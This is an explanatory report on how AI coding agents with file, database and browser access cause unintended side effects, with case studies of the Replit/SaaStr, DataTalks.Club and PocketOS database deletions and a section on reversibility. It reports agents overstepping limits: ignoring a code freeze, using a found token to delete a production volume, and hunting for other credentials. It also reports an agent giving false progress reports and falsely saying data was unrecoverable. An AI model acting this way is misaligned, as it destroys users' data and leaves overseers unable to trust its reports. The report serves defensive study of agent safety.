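# Real-world side effects of AI agents with file system, database and browser access

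## How does an AI agent act on files, databases and websites?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again. A language model by itself produces only text, so a chatbot's bad answer does nothing until a person acts on it. An agent directly runs commands on a computer, changes records in a database or clicks through a website, so its mistakes can delete a folder or send an email that should not have gone out, even when no attacker is involved.

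Most agents with access to files, databases and websites write software. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents as the dominant kind among those that run on a user's own machine, with millions of users. People also use agents to administer computers, analyse data and handle everyday computing tasks. Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, are good examples because both companies have published detailed descriptions of how their products work.

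### The agent loop

The model acts on files, databases and websites only through a harness, a program that carries out the model's requests and decides which of them need permission. Anthropic writes that "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it."

The harness sends the model the user's request, the conversation so far and a list of available tools. The model replies with text, a tool call (a structured request to do something), or both. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) gives an example in which the call names a tool ("shell") and supplies its arguments: the command `cat README.md`, which prints the contents of a file, and the folder in which to run it. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model.

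Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a small task in which the user types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". Here, auth.ts is a file of code, and a test is a short program that checks whether the code behaves as intended. The model's first tool call is a request to run the tests. The harness first checks this call against its permission rules, which may allow it, block it or require the user's approval. If the rules allow it, the tests run and the model receives their output, which shows three failures. The model then requests the contents of two files, requests an edit to one, and runs the tests again. All three pass. The model then writes "Fixed the auth bug, all three tests pass now", and the loop ends because this message contains no tool call.

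If the harness had refused the edit, the model would have received a rejection message instead of a result. According to Anthropic, the model then typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. Trying a different approach is useful when it is safer, but worrying when it is another way to take the same action. In Claude Code's auto mode, the harness therefore adds an instruction to each refusal, telling the model to find a safer approach and not to work around the block, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains.

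The model learns about the computer only through what the tools return, which can be very little. For example, a command that builds a program prints a few lines of progress but doesn't list the files it changed. Zhong and colleagues conclude that neither users nor agents can reliably determine what a command does to the file system, before or after it runs.

An agent is also limited by how much text its model can take in at once, and each result adds to the conversation. When a session nears that limit, the harness replaces the history with a summary, a step known as context compaction. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that detailed instructions from early in a conversation may be lost in this step. A user who typed "leave the customer database alone" at the start of a session therefore cannot assume that the model still has that instruction hours later. The document advises users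 to put lasting rules in a file that the harness loads at the start of every session.

### Three kinds of access

The oldest and broadest kind of access is the shell, the program in which people type commands to a computer. Anthropic says Claude Code can run "any command you could run". That includes commands that install software, move or delete folders, and change other programs' settings. Harnesses also have built-in tools for common tasks such as reading, searching and editing files. The harness implements these tools itself, so it can check which file each call concerns and refuse calls involving files outside the project. It does not have this control over a shell command, which may start any program on the machine. Zhong and colleagues point out that a harness can match the text of a command against a list of patterns, but blocking `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, does not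 stop a line of Python that deletes the same files.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) cites "clean the folder" and "reset the branch" as simple instructions that can mask dangerous operations. A branch is a separate line of work in Git, which most programmers use to keep a project's history. One way of resetting a branch discards every change not yet saved to that history.

An agent can also act on databases and cloud services. A company typically keeps its customer records in a database and rents the servers that run its website from a cloud provider, and both accept instructions from programs as well as from people. An agent can send these instructions from the shell or through a connector, which usually follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for attaching outside services to agents. Either way, one line may remove a table of records, shut down a server or make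 someone an administrator. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that, during a long session, tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs its software. The agent also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs then running on hundreds of processors, but an automatic check stopped it.

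Protections for the shell do not necessarily extend to connectors. Codex runs its shell commands in a sandbox, which limits the files, networks and systems they can reach. Bolin notes that this sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool, and that tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex always requests approval before calling a connector's tool if it is labelled "destructive". This safeguard depends on the connector's developer labelling the tools correctly.

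An agent with a browser can use websites that offer no interface for programs. The harness gives the model the page as text or as a screenshot, and the model returns an address to open, a place to click or words to type. If the browser is the user's own, it is probably already logged in to an email account, several shops and perhaps the administration page of a business, so the agent does not need passwords for them. It can send a message, place an order, cancel a subscription or publish a draft, and the website's server receives the same request as if the account's owner had pressed the button.

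### Permissions, credentials and live systems

Whether it acts on files, databases or websites, an agent usually has the permissions of the person who started it. Zhong and colleagues point out that an agent working on local files runs commands with the user's own privileges. The operating system normally applies the same rules to a command from the agent as to one the user typed. A chief engineer's agent can therefore do much more than an intern's.

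Beyond the local machine, an agent's permissions depend on its credentials. A credential is a password, key or token that lets its holder act on a system, and its scope is the set of systems and actions it works for. A narrow token might only let its holder read invoices, while a broad one might allow any change to the company's cloud account. Anthropic reports a case in which someone asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing information, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control over the account. That role would have been enough for the task, but it would also have allowed many actions that nobody had asked for.

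A credential also works for purposes other than the one it was issued for. Programmers often leave keys in configuration files, where an agent with file access can read them. In one example that Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, an agent met a login error partway through a task and began to search systematically through settings and configuration files for other tokens. Any token it found might have belonged to a different job. The credentials an agent can reach determine what it can do, which is often far more than the user requested.

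Software companies call the systems and data that real customers depend on production. They usually also keep copies, called staging, for trying out changes before customers see them. A mistaken command in staging may waste an afternoon, but in production it can take a shop offline or erase its orders. Because staging is meant to resemble production, the two may look almost identical from inside a shell, and sometimes only a name or an address in a configuration file distinguishes them. Anthropic's list of its past incidents includes an agent that attempted migrations, which change a database's structure, on a production database.

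### Permission modes

Harnesses let the user decide how much an agent may do without approval. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes the options in Claude Code. In Manual mode, the harness shows an approval prompt before most file edits, shell commands and network connections. A mode for accepting edits skips the prompt for changes inside the working folder and for a few common file commands, including `rm`. Plan mode lets the agent explore and propose changes without editing the user's source files. In auto mode, a second model reviews actions instead of the user and blocks those that appear to go beyond the request. A mode that bypasses permissions lets nearly everything run, but the user's rules forbidding particular actions still apply.

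Interactive sessions in a terminal or in the editor VS Code now start in auto mode unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. Before that change, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed, so users weren't asked for approval, according to figures Anthropic published in August 2026.

Two settings control what Codex can do. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that the sandbox limits what commands can reach, while the approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask before going past those limits. By default, Codex can edit files in the current workspace and run routine commands there without network access, and it must ask before doing anything beyond that. These requests go to the user, though OpenAI also offers a reviewer agent that can handle them. "Full access" removes both the sandbox and the approval requests.

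Other products set different limits. Zhong and colleagues compared six harnesses and found that the built-in tools of Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot blocked access to files outside the project, whereas Cursor's allowed it without user approval. Codex and Cursor ran shell commands in a sandbox by default but offered to rerun a failed command outside it. Three others had a sandbox that was off by default, and OpenCode had none. A user who switches products may lose a protection without noticing.

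### How long agents work alone

An approval prompt works only if somebody is there to read it, and agents increasingly run unattended. A session may run to hundreds of rounds of the loop. In Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, the loop has no limit on rounds unless the developer sets one, and Anthropic says that auto mode nudges the model to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. At Nuro, an Anthropic customer, agents do research overnight and submit finished code changes by morning.

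In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measure a model's independence by how long a task it can complete on half its attempts, where length is the time a skilled person would need. The best public models could handle tasks of about one hour in March 2025, and the group now reports that capabilities are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. The measure counts successes, so it doesn't show what state a failed attempt leaves the machine in.

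OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers who use coding agents throughout the day, often in several sessions at once, on well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher up to a few days. People still direct the work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents finish 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help but fail three quarters of complex coding tasks in one specialised area. Agents therefore work unsupervised for long stretches, although they are less reliable than an employer would expect an employee with the same access to be.

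### What can go wrong, and why

A side effect is a change to the world that the task did not require and the user did not want. If someone asks an agent to free up disk space by emptying the trash, and the agent also deletes a folder of old tax records, the loss of the records is a side effect. An irreversible effect is a change that nobody can undo with acceptable effort or expense, such as the deletion of the only copy of a manuscript. Whether a change can be undone often depends on where it happens. For example, Claude Code can rewind its own edits to local files but not its changes to a remote database.

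Blast radius means everything that one action or one credential could damage. A key to a single test database puts only that database at risk, while an administrator's key to a cloud account may put every server in the company and the backups at risk. Anthropic combined blast radius and reversibility in a scale for grading harmful sessions. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10.

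Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. The agent may misjudge how much an action will affect, for example by treating a shared resource as a private test copy. It may be overeager and go beyond what the user authorised to help with the task, such as by using a credential it happened to find. An attacker may have planted instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads, which is known as prompt injection. Or the model may be pursuing a goal of its own.

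Honest mistakes and overeager actions differ in principle but can be hard to tell apart in real cases. An agent that mistakes production for staging has a fact wrong, and the right fact would have stopped it. An agent that uses somebody else's token may have every fact right but lack permission. When a user said "cancel my job", an agent searched the cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. It guessed at a fact and also decided to act on the guess. Anthropic attributes to overeagerness an incident in which an agent deleted remote branches after misinterpreting an instruction, which could equally be called a mistake. In both categories the agent is trying to do what the user wants, so there is no hostile text to detect and no hidden aim to uncover. For that reason, the rest of this report treats them together, and it covers planted instructions and models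 with goals of their own only where a study's figures include them.

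## What happened in the documented cases of deleted data?

Three people have publicly described how their agents deleted live databases, two of them at length. In two of the cases, the company that ran the platform responded. None of the cases involved an attacker. Nearly everything known about them comes from people with a stake in the story, so it matters who made each claim.

### Replit and SaaStr, July 2025

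Replit lets people build apps in a web browser by describing what they want to an agent, a practice known as vibe coding. Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, set out to build an app for that community on Replit. Lemkin began posting about the experiment on 11 July 2025 and gave himself 30 days, according to Gil in *Replit’s AI Agent Wipes Company’s Codebase During Vibecoding Session*.

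Gil reports that by the fourth day, well before the deletion, the agent was overwriting parts of the app on its own to fix bugs, producing false reports and filling the database with made-up people. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* adds that one report wrongly described almost all of the app's systems as working. In a file of standing instructions, Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing without explicit permission and to show every proposed change first. He also declared a "code and action freeze", a period in which nobody may alter the software. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters.

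The freeze was only text that the model read. SaaStr writes that Replit's architecture made it impossible to enforce a true freeze. The agent was also working directly on the live data, because Replit then used a single database for previewing, testing and running an app. Lemkin's team had not realised this and lists it as its own oversight.

On about the eighth day, the agent ran a query and the database appeared to be empty. It then ran `npm run db:push`. What this command does depends on the project, but in many projects it changes the database's structure to match the one described in the code, and it may delete tables that do not fit. The records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies were gone. The details of the query and the command come from the agent's own later messages, which Lemkin published as screenshots. The deletion itself is better supported, because Replit's chief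 executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on 20 July that the agent had deleted data from the production database.

The agent then falsely told Lemkin that a rollback would not work and that it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin recovered the data himself, as Fortune (2025) reported. Replit blamed hallucination, according to SFist (2025). SaaStr's more practical explanation is that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, though Lemkin did. The Stack points out that the "quick start" guide described the rollback feature and its effect on databases, and faults him for taking the agent's word.

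The order of events does not fit well with the claim, common in press reports and also made by SaaStr itself, that the agent tried to conceal the deletion. The agent invented people and produced false reports days before the deletion, so it cannot have done this to hide it. Afterwards, it told the owner that the data could never be recovered, which is hard to reconcile with an attempt to conceal the loss.

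Accounts also differ on how much was at stake. The records were real, but according to heise online, Lemkin called the app a demo and put his own loss at about 100 hours of work. The Stack considers "production" too grand a word for a quickly built pet project. It also says Lemkin never published his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, so outsiders cannot check what information the agent had when it ran the command.

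Masad called the deletion "unacceptable", offered a refund and promised a postmortem. Replit began giving every app separate development and production databases and started work on a planning-only mode for the agent. Replit now states in its documentation that the agent cannot modify the production database and reads live data through a read-only copy. The agent can still affect production indirectly. If it removes a column from the development database, publishing the app removes that column from production too, although Replit first flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval. Lemkin kept using the product, but told Fortune that he would now challenge the agent's claims about the database instead of relying on them.

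### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, a community that offers courses in data engineering. Its course platform ran on servers rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS), which he managed with Terraform, a tool that builds cloud systems from a written description. Terraform records what it has built in a state file. The command `terraform plan` lists the differences between the description and the state file, `terraform apply` makes the changes, and `terraform destroy` removes everything recorded in the state file.

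*How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* gives a timeline of the night of 26 February 2026, when Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a small website, AI Shipping Labs, to AWS. To save perhaps five to ten dollars a month, he told the agent to add the site to the Terraform setup that already ran his course platform. Claude advised him to keep the two separate, but he overruled it. Sharing the setup meant that a mistake with the new site could also affect the course platform.

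He started at about ten in the evening on a new computer. The state file was still on the old one, so Terraform had no record of the existing servers. He let the agent run `plan` and then `apply`, and saw Terraform creating a long list of resources that should already have existed. He stopped it, but it had already created some duplicates. When he asked why, the agent correctly explained that Terraform was running as if nothing had been set up yet.

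Grigorev told the agent to identify the duplicates with the AWS command-line tool and to delete only those. Meanwhile, he fetched the archived Terraform folder from his old computer, including the old state file, and pointed the agent to it to compare the two sets of resources. When the agent unpacked the archive, the old state file replaced the new one, which Grigorev did not notice. The agent then wrote that it could not finish the job with the command-line tool and would run `terraform destroy`, which would be "cleaner and simpler". Terraform had created the duplicates, so removing them with Terraform seemed logical to Grigorev, and he let the agent go ahead.

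The plan should have worked with the new state file, which recorded only the duplicates. But once the missing old file was available again, the agent used it for the deletion command instead of just for comparison. The old file recorded the course platform, so the command removed the platform's database, private network, computing cluster and the machines that directed traffic to it. Fortune (2026) traced the disaster to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, but that mistake explains the duplicates and not the deletion.

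Grigorev discovered the loss when he found the course platform offline. The database had held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries, with 1,943,200 rows in one table. Its automatic snapshots also seemed to be gone. The event log listed one that AWS had made at 2 a.m. that day, but nothing opened when he clicked on the entry.

Around midnight he upgraded to a support plan that added about 10 percent to his bill, and AWS replied within about 40 minutes. It confirmed that it had received a request to delete everything, including snapshots. Its staff then found a snapshot on their side that did not appear in his console, and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. Until then, he had to consider that all the records from older courses might be permanently lost.

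"This incident was my fault," Grigorev writes. He had delegated commands that he should have run himself, and had relied on backups without fully testing that he could restore them. The account is his alone, but it is easier to believe than most because it is technically specific and unflattering to him. Afterwards he took away the agent's permission to run commands or write files for Terraform. The agent now produces a plan, which he reviews and carries out himself. He also moved the state file to shared storage, turned on deletion protection and set up backups outside Terraform's control. Every night an automatic job builds a new database from the latest backup and checks that it can be read. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he argued that limiting what an agent can reach matters more than trying to block every dangerous command.

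### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. Its founder, Jer Crane, used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. He rented his servers from a cloud provider called Railway. Crane wrote a long statement about the case, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, and Abdelwahab wrote one for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

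The agent was doing a routine task in staging when it encountered a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, a unit of storage that can hold a database. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It searched for the token it needed and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web addresses for PocketOS's services. He did not know that it also worked for everything else in the account.

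The agent then sent Railway a single web request containing the token, the instruction `volumeDelete` and the identifier of the volume that held the production database. Railway's server handled it like a request from any other program with a valid token and did not require confirmation. By Crane's account, the deletion took nine seconds. It also removed the volume's backups, as Railway's documentation warned it would. The most recent copy Crane could restore was three months old.

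Crane restored that copy and spent Saturday helping his customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. People were arriving to collect cars from companies that had no record of them. Some of his newest customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment system kept billing them.

The deletion happened on Friday 24 April 2026, the date given by Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* and AI Incident Database's *Railway API*. Crane wrote on Saturday 25 April that it had happened "yesterday afternoon", and he placed it one day after an announcement that Railway made on 23 April. Euronews (2026) and Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, instead counted from Saturday, when Crane's post appeared. Accounts also differ on when Crane announced the recovery. Leib gives Sunday 26 April, while the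 copy of the announcement in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) is dated 27 April, probably because of a difference in time zones.

Crane first posted that three months of reservations were gone. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) also describes "significant data loss". Both accounts describe the situation before the recovery. Crane then announced that Railway had recovered the data, and Abdelwahab writes that the customer is "back up with all their data". PocketOS's customers therefore went without recent records for about two days but apparently lost none permanently.

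Railway could restore the data because it kept "disaster backups" at another site, meant for events such as hardware failure. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X within ten minutes of the deletion, but more than 30 hours later Railway still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible. Leib quotes Crane as saying that Cooper had the data restored within 30 minutes of finding out. Those 30 minutes began when the two men were in direct contact.

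Crane says that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, and that the process for creating them gave no warning. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens did exist, including ones restricted to a single project or environment, but concedes that the process did not make the right choice obvious. A token restricted to staging would have protected the production volume. However, none of the tokens he lists could be limited to managing web addresses, which supports Crane's complaint about the lack of limits by operation.

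Cooper told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" had been granted a token with full permissions. When critics said that Crane had given the agent too much access, he replied, "Didn’t give it access, it found it," according to Information Age. Both descriptions are partly accurate, because Crane had stored a powerful token without knowing its scope, and the agent used it for a purpose that nobody had approved.

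Before the incident, customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through the API took effect immediately. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to both and also delays the deletion of backups. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the incident. Crane told Leib that he was "still extremely bullish on AI" and would keep using it every day.

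### Reports from autumn 2026

Similar stories with less evidence behind them kept appearing in the autumn of 2026. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports a developer's claim that Claude Code deleted tens of thousands of files from a live project. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) summarises a report in the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* about the reality competition *The Challenge Sverige*. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* describes the experience of William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, who published it as a warning to others.

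| Report | What happened | Whose word it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| TechRadar, 25 September | Claude Code deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds | One person: a developer whose Reddit post has since been deleted |
| Landymore, 14 October | The final cut of a whole season vanished and the backup failed. The raw footage survives, so the producers must edit the season again | Unnamed sources blame an AI agent. The broadcaster, TV4, confirms the loss but blames a "human factor" |
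| Tom's Hardware, 6 November | Claude deleted a year of lecture notes and the current syllabus during a page-numbering task. Dropbox, a file-storage service, still had copies | One person: Baude, under his own name |

The Swedish case is the most expensive of these and the least certain to have involved an AI agent. TV4 has moved the start of the season from 22 November to the following year. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, denied that an AI agent had "acted independently", which, as Landymore notes, leaves open the possibility that somebody was using one. If a person made the mistake, they may want to blame software, while the broadcaster may prefer to blame human error rather than an AI agent acting on its own. Baude's account is more credible because he put his name to it and had little to gain from it.

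### Agents' apologies as evidence

Several of these agents produced apologies, which became the best-known part of the stories. Baude's agent blamed its own "carelessness". Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and rated the severity of the incident 95 out of 100, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. The PocketOS agent listed the rules it had broken, and Crane treats its answer as testimony, calling it "the agent on the record, in writing."

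An agent's later explanation of why it deleted data is weak evidence of the actual reason. The model generates a reply that fits the conversation so far. Because the conversation contains the command, the reply can describe fairly reliably what the agent did. But the conversation does not contain the process that led the model to choose the command, except for any reasons the model wrote down at the time, so the explanation is a reconstruction. Live Science similarly notes that such text follows patterns in the training data and the conversation, and adds that agents tend to say what will appease the user.

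The wording of a question can also affect an agent's account of what it did. Lemkin asked his agent whether it had deleted the entire database without permission during a freeze, and it said it had. When Crane asked the PocketOS agent for an explanation, it could list the rules it had broken because they were part of its instructions. The list impressed Crane because it seemed to show that the agent had known the rules, but it does not show that they played any part in the agent's decision.

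Replit's agent also gives a direct reason for caution about an agent's explanations of its own behavior. The agent that "admitted" to panicking also told Lemkin that his data could not be recovered, which was false. Both statements came from the same model in the same dispute, so anyone who accepts the first as evidence of what happened inside the model would have had no good reason to doubt the second.

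An explanation of this sort may still be correct. The PocketOS agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, which fits both the task and the request it sent. But the task and the request fit equally well with the model never having considered the difference between staging and production, and the apology isn't enough to establish which happened. Abdelwahab allows for both possibilities when he writes that agents often lack that distinction or have a mistaken idea of it.

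What an agent writes before it acts is better evidence than what it writes afterward. Grigorev's agent gave its reason before it ran `terraform destroy`, when nobody was angry and the outcome was still unknown. That text was also in the model's context when it requested the command, so it may well have influenced the choice. But it omitted the decisive fact, which was that the state file had been replaced. The best evidence of what happened is a record made by the system that carried out the action. Crane and Railway disagree about a good deal, but both published the same deletion request, and neither disputes what it did.

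### What the cases share and where they differ

In the three main cases, the agent had valid credentials, and the database or cloud provider carried out its instruction as designed. Each of the two best-documented commands would have been nearly harmless if one assumption had been correct. The command in Grigorev's case would have removed only duplicates if the newer state file had still been there, and the one in Crane's would have deleted only test data if the volume had belonged to staging alone. The assumption behind the Replit command is harder to establish because the main source for it is the agent's apology.

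Each mistake could reach live data because the owner's test work and live systems were connected. They shared a database at SaaStr, a Terraform setup at DataTalks.Club, and a token that worked across the whole account at PocketOS. Lemkin and Crane did not know about the connection, but Grigorev had created it himself that evening, against the agent's advice.

All three owners believed for a while that they had lost data for good, but all three got it back. Lemkin could have restored his at any time, but the agent misled him. Grigorev and Crane needed their providers' help because only the providers' staff could see the surviving copies.

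The cases differ most clearly in what the user had allowed. Lemkin had forbidden all changes. Crane had not asked for any deletion, and his project's rules told the agent not to take destructive steps on its own. Grigorev had asked for deletions, read the agent's announcement and decided not to intervene. An approval prompt would therefore have had a good chance of saving the data at PocketOS, because a request to delete a volume would have looked out of place in a staging task. At DataTalks.Club, a prompt would probably have changed nothing, because Grigorev had already considered the command and thought it was right.

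## Which effects can be undone, and which cannot?

Lemkin, Grigorev and Crane all got their data back because a copy survived somewhere the agent's command had not reached. It is hard to tell from the command alone whether such a copy exists. The same deletion may set someone back a few seconds or several years of work, depending on whether the same contents are stored elsewhere, who can access them and what has happened since the deletion.

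*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring something exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever makes the repair must already be able to write that state back without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the changed state. Grigorev's snapshot met the first condition but not the second, because only Amazon's staff could reach it.

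Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes by how fully they can be undone: no effect, restorable, compensable (a further action reaches an acceptable substitute at a known cost), hard to recover, and irreversible. They drafted labels for 536 tools that agents can call through MCP connectors. Of the 203 tools that change anything, they labelled 115 irreversible. But when Sufi reviewed a sample with suggestions from an AI model, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, and most of the others were more pessimistic. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who might see the change and who could repair it, which are not clear from a tool's name.

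### One deletion in six settings

Suppose a small shop asks an agent to delete its test orders, and the agent also deletes a real order from a customer named Alice. At first the shop keeps each order as a text file in a project folder.

If the shop has committed Alice's file to Git, one command can restore the order from the latest commit. A commit stores the contents of every tracked file at that moment in a hidden folder named `.git`, and the agent has deleted only the working copy. However, Zhong and colleagues point out that an agent can delete or overwrite `.git` like any other folder. A copy of the history on another machine would survive that, unless the agent also has a credential for changing it.

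If Alice ordered this morning and nobody has committed the file containing her order, Git cannot restore it. If the shop committed the file last week and has edited it since, Git restores last week's version, without the later edits. Git also does not save files outside the project or files the user has told it to ignore, which Zhong and colleagues note are often sensitive or very large. The shell command `rm` normally bypasses the desktop's trash folder too, so an order that Git has not saved survives only if another program was copying it, as Dropbox was for Baude's lecture notes.

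The shop now moves its orders into a database, where Alice's order is one row in a table. Databases group changes into transactions, which take effect completely or not at all. *Transactions*, from the manual for the widely used database PostgreSQL, explains that a transaction starts with `BEGIN` and becomes permanent with `COMMIT`. Until then, other users cannot see the changes, and `ROLLBACK` cancels them all. If the agent deletes Alice's row in a transaction and notices the mistake before committing, it can fully undo the deletion, because nobody else has seen the table without her row.

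An agent may be unable to roll back a database change because the change has already been committed. Without a `BEGIN`, PostgreSQL commits each statement as soon as it succeeds, and some connectors also commit automatically. Waghmare and Sufi tested a tool through which agents write to SQLite, a small database that runs inside other programs. The tool committed every change before it returned a result to the agent, so a later `ROLLBACK` could not undo the change.

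After the commit, recovering Alice's order requires another copy of it. If the agent read and saved the row before deleting it, it can write the row back. The shop may also make a nightly snapshot (a copy of the whole database at one moment), but last night's snapshot contains the order only if Alice had already placed it. Some applications avoid the problem with soft deletion, which marks a row as deleted and hides it but leaves the data in place. Removing the mark restores the order unless a cleanup job has already deleted the row permanently.

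Point-in-time recovery can return a database to a moment between snapshots. PostgreSQL writes every change to a log before applying it to the data files. PostgreSQL's *Continuous Archiving and Point-in-Time Recovery (PITR)* describes how an administrator can restore an older copy of the database, replay the archived log from that point and stop at any moment. If an agent deletes an order that a customer placed an hour earlier, after the last snapshot, stopping the replay just before the deletion brings the order back.

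This method restores the whole database installation, not a single row, so it is safer to run the recovery on a separate copy and then move the missing row across. In Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, for example, the recovered database appears as a new service next to the original, which keeps running. The shop must have switched the feature on beforehand, because the log is useful only with a copy made before the mistake. If the machine itself is lost, the newest changes may also be missing, because PostgreSQL archives each segment of the log only when it is complete.

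In the last setting, the agent deletes the entire cloud volume that stores the database. On Railway, wiping a volume also deletes all its snapshots, which is why PocketOS lost its backups along with its data. Railway says that only exported copies kept elsewhere survive the deletion of a volume or project. Google Cloud's *About backups* describes one storage service that keeps backups in a separate vault, so customers can restore them to a new volume after losing the old one. An agent whose credential also covers the vault could still delete those backups.

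Whether lost data can be recovered can depend on how the volume holding it was destroyed. *Production Data Loss* (muckenhammer-create, 2026) is a request for help posted in May 2026 by a Railway customer who had accidentally replaced a volume that held production data. According to the reply, Railway's 48-hour delay covers a volume that the customer has deleted but not one that the customer has wiped. A user who asks an agent for "a fresh database" is unlikely to know whether it will delete the volume or wipe it.

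### Effects that no restore reaches

All of these remedies restore data, but they cannot undo a disclosure. If an agent prints a password in a public log, anyone who read the log before it was deleted may still have the password. The owner can make the leaked password useless by changing it, but nothing similar can be done for a patient's diagnosis or an unpublished manuscript. Waghmare and Sufi therefore treat deliberately sending content to outsiders as irreversible, even when the sender can delete the stored message.

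Emails and payments are hard to undo because someone outside the system now holds what the agent sent. Deleting an email from the "sent" folder doesn't remove the recipient's copy, and the recipient may already have replied, forwarded it or cancelled a meeting because of it. Getting a payment back usually depends on the recipient or a bank.

Decisions that people base on wrong data are harder to trace. If an agent sets a warehouse's stock of winter coats to zero, a buyer might order 5,000 more that afternoon. Restoring the correct figure the next day would take a minute, but it wouldn't cancel the order. Similarly, recovering PocketOS's data didn't help the people who had already come to collect their cars.

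*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the text an agent is working from, which a program can cut back to any earlier point, from the state of the outside world, where rollback may or may not be possible, depending on the action. If only the text is rewound to before the agent sent a payment, the agent has no record of the payment and may send it again. Waghmare and Sufi mention a system called ACRFence that records irreversible effects to constrain such retries.

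Few agent systems can undo their effects outside their own memory, such as payments and deletions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, describes rollback as the rarest capability it examined, and rollback of external effects is rarer still. According to the survey, a system can trace and repair the consequences of a bad record only if it logged which record each action relied on at the time of the action.

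### Why is a refund not an undo?

When an effect cannot be erased, a further action may offset it. Database researchers worked out the theory of such compensating actions decades before AI agents existed. In *SAGAS* (1987), Garcia-Molina and Salem addressed transactions that last for hours or days. A database normally locks the records that a transaction is using, so a long transaction can hold up other users. They proposed splitting a long transaction into a series of short ones, T1 to Tn, which they called a saga. Each short transaction commits and releases its locks as soon as it finishes.

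Each step in a saga is permanent before the next one starts, so `ROLLBACK` cannot undo the earlier steps if a later one fails. The programmer therefore writes a compensating transaction for each step (C1 for T1, C2 for T2, and so on). The system guarantees that either all the steps finish or the compensations for the completed steps run in reverse order. A saga that fails after its third step runs as T1, T2, T3, C3, C2, C1.

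Garcia-Molina and Salem write that a compensating transaction undoes a step "from a semantic point of view", without necessarily returning the database to its earlier state. Their example is an airline booking. Suppose a flight has 100 reservations, a saga adds one, and three other people then book, making 104. To cancel its own booking, the saga must subtract one, leaving 103. Restoring the old figure of 100 would leave the other three bookings out of the count.

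Even the correct cancellation does not undo every effect of a booking. Before the cancellation, someone else may have found the flight full and bought a ticket from another airline. This is possible because other people can see a saga's intermediate state, which an ordinary transaction would hide until it committed. The compensation corrects the first airline's records but does not reverse the other person's purchase.

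A refund does not always undo the effects of a mistaken charge. If an agent charges a customer $900 by mistake and returns the money four days later, the customer's balance is right again. But a rent payment may have bounced in the meantime, and the bank may have charged a fee for it. Waghmare and Sufi note that having a refund function does not by itself show that the consequences of a charge are limited. An apology compensates for even less than a refund. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest following a mistaken letter with a second one that explains the problem, and stopping a cheque by sending a message to the bank. They concede that a transaction that fires a missile may be impossible to undo.

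Their method was designed for a process that stops partway, but an agent's mistake often looks like a success. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (1990) addresses this second case, in which the system detected no error in a transaction and people later discovered that it should never have been committed. Standard database recovery could not undo such a transaction, so the paper developed compensation for this purpose too.

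Compensating actions can also fail. Garcia-Molina and Salem observe that if the compensating program has a bug, the system can neither finish the saga nor cancel it. In practice, they suggest having a programmer fix the problem by hand. arc42's *Saga Pattern*, a modern guide for software architects, lists other problems, including a delayed charge that arrives after its refund. It warns against making a payout or sending an email while a later step could still cancel the whole process, because neither can be retracted.

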